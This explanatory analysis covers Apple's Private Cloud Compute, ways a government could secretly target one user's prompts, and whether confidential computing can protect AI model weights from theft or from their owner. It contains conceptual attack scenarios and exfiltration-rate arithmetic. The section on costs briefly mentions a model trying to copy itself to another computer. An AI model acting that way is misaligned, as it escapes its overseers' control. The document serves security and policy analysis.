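Researchers can work out which settings would be dangerous and press Apple to remove them. They would probably need a leak from inside the company to learn that Apple had used one.

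### Working with a relay company

The relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly keep the user's address apart from the request. AI Engineer (2025), a summary of a conference talk on PCC's design, calls this separation the essential property. A government could end it by ordering Apple and a relay company to match their records. Nobody would have to sign or forge anything, and nothing public would change. Apple and both relay companies are American, so US courts could reach all three.

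Matching the two companies' records would show that a request came from the journalist's home at 9.14 in the morning, but not the text of the request, because neither company can decrypt that text outside a node.

This route is more dangerous when combined with a false node. According to Apple's analysis, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer requests by IP address. An order to both of the companies that run them would achieve that. Whenever the relay reported a connection from the journalist's address, the load balancer could offer only the false node.

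This would defeat non-targetability without a fleet-wide change. Other users' lists would look normal, so pooling them wouldn't expose the targeting. Only the journalist's own records could show that the same node kept appearing, and only if they include the nodes offered. The plan would leave no known public trace, but two companies and everyone involved in certifying the node would have to take part, and it would miss requests the journalist sent from an unfamiliar network.

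### Seizing or opening the servers

A government could also serve an order on a company that houses PCC nodes for Apple. The auditors' report names three such companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and refers to shared facilities around the world. An order to one of these companies might come from a country where Apple has no data centre of its own.

Physically removing a node would yield very little user data. If the software works as promised, the node has already deleted finished requests, and cutting the power destroys the keys to its writable disk. Apple would probably notice the missing node within minutes, but might not be allowed to disclose the removal.

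The attackers could get readable prompts only by extracting them while the node was running. On Apple's own hardware, they would have to get past the tamper switch and the chip's protections. On Google Cloud, they could start from the memory attacks of 2025, but they would also have to get past Apple's checks on the host. Either way, they would see only the small share of requests that reached that machine, unless somebody steered the journalist's requests to it.

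Apple expects the colocation companies to film the entrances to server areas, keep the images for 90 days and review access to the buildings every quarter. These records might expose a break-in, but they are less useful if the company that keeps them is under the same secret order.

### Withdrawing the service

Apple could refuse to change PCC and shut it down in the country demanding the change. The shutdown would be obvious immediately. Any benefit to the government would depend on where people sent their requests instead.

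If users ran the model on their own device, there would be nothing new to collect, but if they turned to an ordinary chatbot, its operator could read their prompts and hand them over. Apple Intelligence can already pass requests to ChatGPT, and according to Apple's description for the auditors, PCC doesn't process these. App developers face the same choice. In June 2026, a developer asked on Apple's developer forum, in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, what apps should do about the gaps in availability in the EU and China. The options listed were to rely on the device alone, switch to another provider or disable the AI features.

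Apple could also withdraw the service from one person. Its Identity Service identifies the device requesting an eligibility token, so Apple could stop issuing tokens to the journalist's device. When Dittmar and colleagues made a Mac use expired tokens, it displayed a message that the service was currently unavailable. The journalist might take that message for an outage and paste the text into another chatbot. A colleague could confirm that PCC still worked for other people, but the journalist would not know the reason for the block, because Apple also blocks devices for heavy use.

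### Does the risk of detection protect users?

Defenders of PCC argue that it changes what a government has to ask for. At an ordinary AI service, one authorised employee can look up an account and send its contents to the police without the public knowing. With PCC, the most direct way to get one person's prompts is to replace the software on every node, which leaves a permanent entry in a public log. An agency that depends on secrecy may decide this isn't worth the risk.

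The design could also help Apple in court. Judges weigh the burden of an order, and Apple could object that this one would make it search every user's prompts to find one person's. The government would reply that the release keeps only the journalist's prompts, so other users lose nothing. That reply becomes more persuasive the more precisely the software can select prompts.

A commenter in a November 2024 Hacker News discussion, *Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, argued that the US government can force a company to stay silent but cannot force it to make false claims. This argument applies better to a false certificate, which contains an untrue statement about a machine, than to an altered release, whose log entry would be accurate. No court is known to have ruled on either case.

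Critics answer that Apple controls too much for any of this to constrain it. Apple designs the nodes' chips, writes the server software, runs the log and updates the phones. Users who fear a secret order must hope that Apple refuses or someone involved speaks out. mike_hearn doubted that this was a convincing safeguard, given Apple's legal resources and reputation for preventing leaks.

Critics in the 2024 discussion also cited government demands for records of the push notifications that Apple and Google deliver to phones. Senator Ron Wyden revealed the demands in December 2023, and Apple said that the US government had prohibited it from discussing the matter. The critics took this as proof that Apple will conceal surveillance when the law requires it. A defender replied that Apple had only followed the law. Another defender, abalone, thought PCC would protect users against a subpoena or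 a rogue employee, but conceded that it doesn't guard heavily against deception by Apple itself.

The defenders have the better case on altered releases. Apple already held the notification records, so handing them over changed nothing that outsiders could inspect, whereas an altered release would leave evidence that Apple couldn't remove unnoticed. But an agency that needs only a month of prompts may not care if researchers find the alteration on day 104.

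The critics are right about phone updates, settings and relays, because Apple could change these to comply with an order without leaving a record in the log. A government would presumably choose whichever change was least detectable. The law may make that difficult, because the least detectable change, altering one person's phone, would require the kind of order that Apple fought hardest in 2016.

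### What would make a secret change harder

Immediate publication would shorten the delay. If Apple published each binary on the day it logged the release, the researcher in the example could find the copying code on day 14, while the copying was still happening. Phones could enforce this by requiring a signed statement from an outside archive that it held the binary. Apple has not adopted immediate publication. iPhones share some of the code, and publishing it immediately could expose flaws before Apple had fixed them. Apple could reduce that risk by giving the binaries to a few outside reviewers first.

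Reproducible builds, which PCC lacks, would make the review faster because researchers could work from the changed source code instead of machine code. Apple has published only part of the source, under a 90-day licence, as the developer Saagar Jha noted in remarks quoted on Michael Tsai's blog in October 2024. Reproducible builds would help expose an altered release but wouldn't prevent one, and they wouldn't help against a false node.

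Log witnesses would stop Apple from showing some phones a log entry that it hid from researchers. IPng, a small Swiss network operator, already runs witnesses for testing and staging, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. It has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs, but its production witness has no launch date. Apple has not announced any witnesses for PCC. A witness checks only that the log's history is intact, so it would still sign an entry for a release that copied prompts.

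To block that release, an outside co-signer would have to examine the software before phones accepted it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes three levels of transparency, in which the reviewers are the company itself, third parties and the wider community. PCC lets the community inspect releases but doesn't wait for its approval. If phones required signatures from two out of three reviewers in different countries, an order to Apple alone would no longer be enough. Such a requirement, which PCC doesn't have, would slow releases, including urgent security fixes.

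Independent roots of trust make a false node harder to certify. Apple has announced them for Google Cloud but not for its own nodes. They offer less protection against the US government than against Apple, because Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American companies. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* adds that they don't protect against an approved release that misuses the data it receives. The paper also considers letting users choose the cloud provider or the country, which could put their requests beyond one government's reach. It concludes that this would change whom users have to trust but wouldn't remove the need for trust.

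The phone enforces all these checks, so its own software needs similar protection. Apple could log every iPhone update publicly and have phones refuse any version not in the log, though it has announced nothing of this kind. A version made for one journalist would then have to appear in the log, as would an update that removed this requirement.

The table assumes that Apple obeys the order and says nothing.

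| Change | What somebody must sign or forge | Who must take part | Public trace | Who could notice, and how soon | Remedy, and whether PCC has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server release that copies prompts | Apple signs a real release and logs its true measurement | Apple's engineers, reviewers and release staff | Log entry on day 0; binary by day 90 | Researchers, on day 104 in the example or much later | Immediate publication, reproducible builds, outside co-signers: no |
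| False node | False certificate from Apple; also a second company's signature on Google Cloud | Three Apple teams, with the observer and auditors deceived | None known | Auditors, after up to about five months | Independent roots: announced for Google Cloud only |
| Altered phone software | Apple signs an update | Apple | None in PCC's log | Researchers, within weeks if everyone gets it; perhaps never if one phone does | Public log of phone updates: no |
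| Changed settings or data files | Possibly nothing new | A few Apple engineers | None known | Apple employees; outsiders perhaps never | Attestation of all live settings: no sign of it |
| Records matched with a relay | Nothing | Apple and Cloudflare or Fastly | None | Employees of either company; outsiders perhaps never | Relays under different governments: no |
| Seized or opened servers | Nothing, unless the attackers also forge attestations | Colocation company or Google, plus hardware specialists | None known | Apple, probably within minutes if a node goes offline; the public perhaps never | Hardware ledger: announced for Google Cloud only |
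| Service withdrawn | Nothing | Apple | Obvious if it affects a whole country; an error message if it affects one person | Everyone at once, or the blocked user within minutes | Capable models on the device: for simpler tasks only |

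## Whether the same design could protect model weights

Apple built PCC so that nobody at the company could read users' requests. Some AI developers hope to use the same kind of server to protect the weights of their best models. The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that the two aims go together, because if only the sealed servers can decrypt a model's weights, a thief has to break the same protections that guard users' prompts. The argument works well for thieves, but less well for the developer, who had the weights before any server did.

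Weights are worth stealing because they hold the results of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the policy research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, a thief would need the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer could no longer monitor or limit what the thief did with the model.

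### What PCC does for Apple's own models

The hashes that protect PCC's model files reveal any change to the weights. They don't keep the weights secret, since anyone who can read a file can copy it without changing it.

Apple's promise to publish its server software covers executables but not model weights, which are data. Researchers get only demonstration models, so Apple appears to withhold its production weights. Its 2024 announcement does not mention encrypting them.

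The restrictions that keep prompts inside a running node also make it hard to steal model weights from it. But the nodes download their models from elsewhere, so at least one copy of the weights must exist outside them, and that copy would be an easier target.

### How to seal the weights

The fullest public description of a sealed system for weights is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). (Pattern Labs, a security firm, has since renamed itself Irregular.) It works like this:

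1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in a key server. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A server starts a small program called the loader in an isolated part of its memory, and the hardware measures it.
3. The loader sends the key server an attestation, which contains the measurement and a new public key.
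4. The key server checks the measurement against its list of approved loaders. If it finds a match, it decrypts the data key and encrypts it again to the loader's public key.
5. The loader recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips.

This is close to what happens in PCC, except that the key server takes the phone's place. An administrator who copies the AI server's disk gets ciphertext, although a thief might keep it in case someone breaks the encryption later.

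The loader has to be able to decrypt the weights, so their security depends on what else it can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it must use the weights only as needed to run the model. They recommend letting every party read the loader's source code and using reproducible builds to confirm that the binary matches that code. The source can be shared because the loader contains no secrets.

If somebody finds a flaw in an old loader, the developer must take that loader's measurement off the list. Otherwise a thief can start the old version, let it obtain the key in the normal way, and use the flaw to get the weights out.

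Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's own version. Most of the software that serves the model stays outside the sealed part, where engineers can change it often. The loader accepts only programs signed by an automated build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. Anthropic calls the work early. The company relies on its hosting companies for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines, because the features for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips are not yet well established.

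The location of the key server determines who could get around all this:

- **In the developer's cloud account.** This is the easiest to set up. But a thief who takes over an administrator's account can edit the rules for releasing keys, and so can the cloud company.
- **On the developer's own machine.** The cloud company loses its control over the keys, but the developer has to build and defend a key server that is reachable over a network.
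- **Inside the sealed environment.** The key never leaves, which is what RAND recommends against the strongest attackers. Some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only in the memory of a machine that must stay switched on.

### How long a theft takes

Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the sealed servers. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If the only outgoing connection carries one megabyte per second, copying the model takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, which gives a security team time to notice the theft. The limit doesn't protect users' prompts, because a 4 KB prompt, such as a hospital letter, gets out in four thousandths of a second.

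RAND warns that a thief may not need the whole file. A copy that keeps only four bits of each weight can still perform decently. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which handle each token, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND suggests assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. The example model would then count as 100 GB, which a thief could extract in about 28 hours.

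RAND's suggested limits are much tighter than one megabyte per second. In one arrangement, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server returns only 400 KB an hour. At that rate, the full terabyte would take 285 years to extract, and the 100 GB version about 29.

Against state-backed attackers, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance with low-capacity cables, and suggests capping total output at 5% of the weights' size per year. For the example model, this allows 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB per second. At four bytes of text per token, that is roughly 400 tokens per second shared among all users. A chatbot that sends 50 tokens per second to each of 1,000 users needs about 126 times as much. At that chatbot's normal rate, an attacker who disguised the weights as answers could extract the whole terabyte in 58 days.

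RAND's interviewees disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, they may have had different services in mind, because a tight limit suits a model that a few researchers use, but a popular chatbot cannot run under it.

The limit must also cover the total amount that all users take out. RAND gives the example of 50 approved researchers who may each take out 1 GB a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could remove 600 GB a year. That is 60% of the terabyte, far more than the 1% a year that RAND suggests elsewhere for this kind of access.

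Someone can also steal a model's abilities without copying its weights, by sending it many questions and training an imitation on the answers. This is why RAND also recommends looking for unusual patterns of queries. In a later report, RAND notes that training methods can leak through conversations and visible screens, and are harder than weights to keep in one place.

### Who is working on this, and against whom

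OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for AI chips that can prove their identity and decrypt model weights themselves. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached a chip belonging to an authorised party, and no other chip could decrypt them. OpenAI wanted to protect the weights from hackers, cloud engineers and data-centre technicians. It said weights are harder to protect than most valuable secrets because a developer has to keep them online to serve customers and train new models, whereas a cryptocurrency wallet can be kept offline.

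RAND's report, published the same month, set out five levels of security. Level 4 is for attacks by state-backed groups and leading cyber institutions, and level 5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND attached three conditions:

- The hardware must resist physical attack, which GPUs did not at the time.
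- The key to the weights must originate in the sealed environment and stay there.
- The environment must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

The first condition is still a problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for level 5, with contributions from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The gaps it lists in current chips include weak protection against physical attack and the lack of any way to stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data.

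The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", separate networks with no connection to the internet. Only tested and signed code runs there, engineers cannot type commands interactively, and sensitive operations need two people. Hardware caps the outgoing traffic. To stay under the cap, a developer might remove a model's working notes before its answers leave the enclave.

In 2024, RAND called level 5 impossible for the time being, but by August 2026 it thought developers could already use proven technology to build level 5 data centres for running finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings with hardware links that carry data in one direction only. These centres would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

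Commercial products need to protect model weights from their own customers. Google lets organisations run Gemini on their own premises. According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains Google-certified hardware, while Google supplies and manages the software. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which Google says protect both weights and prompts during use, together with Intel's remote attestation. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's on-premises platform supports confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026) announced that the hosting company Cirrascale would offer Gemini this way to customers such as hospitals, banks and defence contractors.

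This arrangement lets a hospital keep patients' letters in the building while Google keeps control of the model. It also gives the customer unlimited time alone with the server, which is when the cheap physical attacks of 2025 are most useful. A hospital is unlikely to try one, but a foreign intelligence service that bought the same hardware through a front company might.

*CloakLM* (2026) aims to protect weights from other users of a shared machine. It scatters and reorders the weights in GPU memory, so that an attacker who reads that memory gets pieces without knowing how they fit together. The method is meant to supplement confidential computing and still requires the GPU's own software to be trustworthy.

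| Work | Attackers it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 proposals | Hackers in storage or on the host; cloud and data-centre staff | Depends on better chips |
| RAND, levels 4 and 5 | State-backed groups; at level 5, the strongest states | Chips open to physical attack; heavy costs for staff |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Anyone who controls the machine outside the sealed part | Covers running a model, not training it |
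| Google, Gemini on premises | The customer | Customer has physical possession |
| *CloakLM* | Other tenants, other GPUs on the network, people tapping the connections | Trusts the GPU's drivers and firmware |
| Thiergart and colleagues | The strongest states and dishonest insiders | Needs hardware and buildings that take years to prepare |
| RAND, inference data centres | The strongest states | Too restrictive for general use |

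Speed is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that confidential mode on NVIDIA's Hopper chips has a performance overhead of less than 7% for most requests, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that, with tuning, newer chips performed almost as well in confidential mode as without it. The results depend on the setup, though. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a steady loss of capacity, and the larger of its two test models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

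Developers also have growing reasons to adopt such a design. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, expects powerful models to remove security bugs from software before release, which would give defenders a lasting advantage. In the summary of a June talk, Clinton (2026) called confidential computing "the control that protects the control" and warned that this advantage would reverse overnight if the weights leaked.

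### How weights differ from a user's data

The table doesn't list the developer as an attacker, but PCC is meant to protect user data even from Apple. Its design can attempt this because of several facts about user data that don't apply to model weights.

The most important difference between protecting user data and protecting weights is who has the secret at the start. A user's hospital letter starts on their phone, which can refuse to send it. Weights start on the developer's training servers. A key server can later refuse to release them to an unknown program, but it follows a list that the developer wrote. The developer also writes the loader and chooses the engineers who approve changes to it.

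PCC needs the letter once, for a few seconds, and can then delete it, but a server needs the weights for every request for as long as the model is in service. The developer also keeps copies for other work, such as training the next version, testing for dangerous abilities and studying why the model behaves as it does, and an attacker could steal the model from any of these copies.

PCC can tolerate a few compromised nodes because each one sees few requests. Spreading requests across nodes also wouldn't protect model weights, because every node that runs a model needs its weights, so compromising one node may be enough to steal all of them. If the model is so large that several machines share it, an attacker would need to compromise that whole group. A system that protects weights therefore has to secure even its weakest server.

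Weights are easier to protect than prompts only because they are larger. A strict limit on outbound traffic can make stealing a terabyte of weights take years, while a prompt is small enough to leak under any practical limit.

The resulting system can protect the weights from a burglar, a curious administrator or a dishonest hosting company. Because one person cannot approve a new loader alone, it can also protect them from a single employee of the developer, though not from the developer as a whole.

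Apple can answer a government demand for old PCC requests by saying that it has none. A developer ordered to hand over a model could not say the same, because it has the weights in its training centre, and the government may not need to order it to write any software. If the only copies were in sealed servers, the developer could still approve a loader that wrote the weights to a disk, much as Apple could approve a PCC release that copied prompts.

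OpenAI's security plan for its OpenAI for Countries programme shows the same division of power. OpenAI promises that no person or organisation will gain access "without our direct approval". This is reassuring if the worry is that a host country will try to gain access without permission, but it gives no protection against a government that can order OpenAI to approve access.

### What it would take to bind the owner

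Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly consider going further. For models with dangerous abilities, they suggest, a developer might want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the developer could not read them directly. They leave the design of such a system for others. At a minimum, it would have to meet four conditions:

1. **Training happens inside the sealed system.** The weights must never exist in readable form outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a weaker alternative, which is to train on well-guarded servers and destroy the unencrypted weights afterwards. Outsiders would then have to trust the developer to destroy every copy.
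2. **No other copies exist.** This includes backups, the partial versions that developers save during training, and the copies that researchers use.
3. **Somebody else can refuse to release the key.** Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers.
4. **The hardware resists its owner.** The developer may have the servers in its own building, with its own staff and as much time as it likes.

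Secret sharing meets the third condition by splitting a key into pieces. Suppose the key is the number 5 and three organisations will guard it. The system picks a random slope, such as 3, draws the line y = 5 + 3x, and gives each organisation one of the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two organisations can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis, at 5. One organisation alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders and enormous numbers. By using a curve instead of a line, the system can require three pieces out of five, or any other combination.

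OpenAI mentions this method as a way to protect the master keys of companies that certify websites. To protect weights, the guardians would have to send their pieces of the key only to an approved loader, which would combine them. If they sent the pieces to the developer's office, the developer could rebuild the key and keep it.

The guardians wouldn't have to approve every restart by hand. Each could run a key server that automatically sends its piece of the key to any loader on its own list, encrypted so that only that loader can read it. The guardians' main decision would be whether to add a new loader when the developer asks. They need the time and skill to read its code, because a guardian who approves every loader will also approve one that copies the weights. They also need to be in different countries, so that no single government can order enough of them to agree.

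Even this would only limit what the owner could do with a finished model. The developer would still have its training data, methods and computers, and could train a similar model without sealing it. That would be slow, expensive and hard to do in secret, because many employees would notice. A government that planned ahead could order the developer to keep a copy of the next model before sealing it.

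### What such a system would cost

The restrictions would affect researchers' daily work. RAND points out that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, need full access to the weights. Safe replacements are difficult to build, because even a function that returns one chosen weight would let a researcher copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times. RAND's alternatives include an isolated room where people can work freely but can't take electronics in or out.

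The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would move interpretability work into the weight enclaves and rule out interactive coding. To try an idea, a researcher would have to write the program, then wait for it to be tested and signed. Each enclave would also have to fit in one building, and transfers above the traffic limit would travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training a model across several sites infeasible.

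Repairs would become slower and riskier. At level 5, RAND would forbid engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a live service. It would also rule out any backup way to recover keys. If the key existed only in one machine's memory and the power failed, the developer would lose a model that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Spreading the key among several machines or guardians reduces that risk but gives a thief more targets.

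A sealed system would have mixed effects on safety work. It would help against a model that tried to copy itself to another computer, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a form of insider threat. The traffic limit applies equally whether a person or a model is sending the data. But if testers discovered that a model was helping people make weapons, the developer would want to examine and retrain it at once, and outside guardians might first have to approve each new diagnostic program. They could approve a standard set of tools in advance, but an unexpected problem may require a tool outside that set.

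Courts and regulators sometimes have good reasons to inspect a model, for instance to find out why it gave advice that led to somebody's death. Guardians with the power to refuse abusive orders could also refuse these legitimate requests. They could agree to run certain inspections inside the sealed system and release only the results. But somebody would still have to decide which governments' requests were legitimate, and guardians chosen by the developer are an odd group to give that power to.

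### An order to use the model

A government may want to use a model without taking its weights. For example, an intelligence agency that wanted to search foreign software for security holes could order the developer to run the model for it. The agency would send its instructions as prompts and receive the results as answers. The approved loader would pass the key server's check, the traffic would stay within its limits, and the weights would never leave the servers.

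Access to the model's answers is enough for many purposes, but a copy of the weights would still be worth more to some governments, because they could retrain it or use it without the developer's knowledge.

Anthropic has suggested that a future loader might run a request only if a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous uses, had signed it. This could block the agency's prompts if the classifier recognised them as dangerous. But the developer would normally train the classifier and could be ordered to change it, unless the guardians also controlled the classifier. If the system also hid prompts from its operator, as PCC does, neither the developer's staff nor the guardians could see what the agency was asking the model to do.
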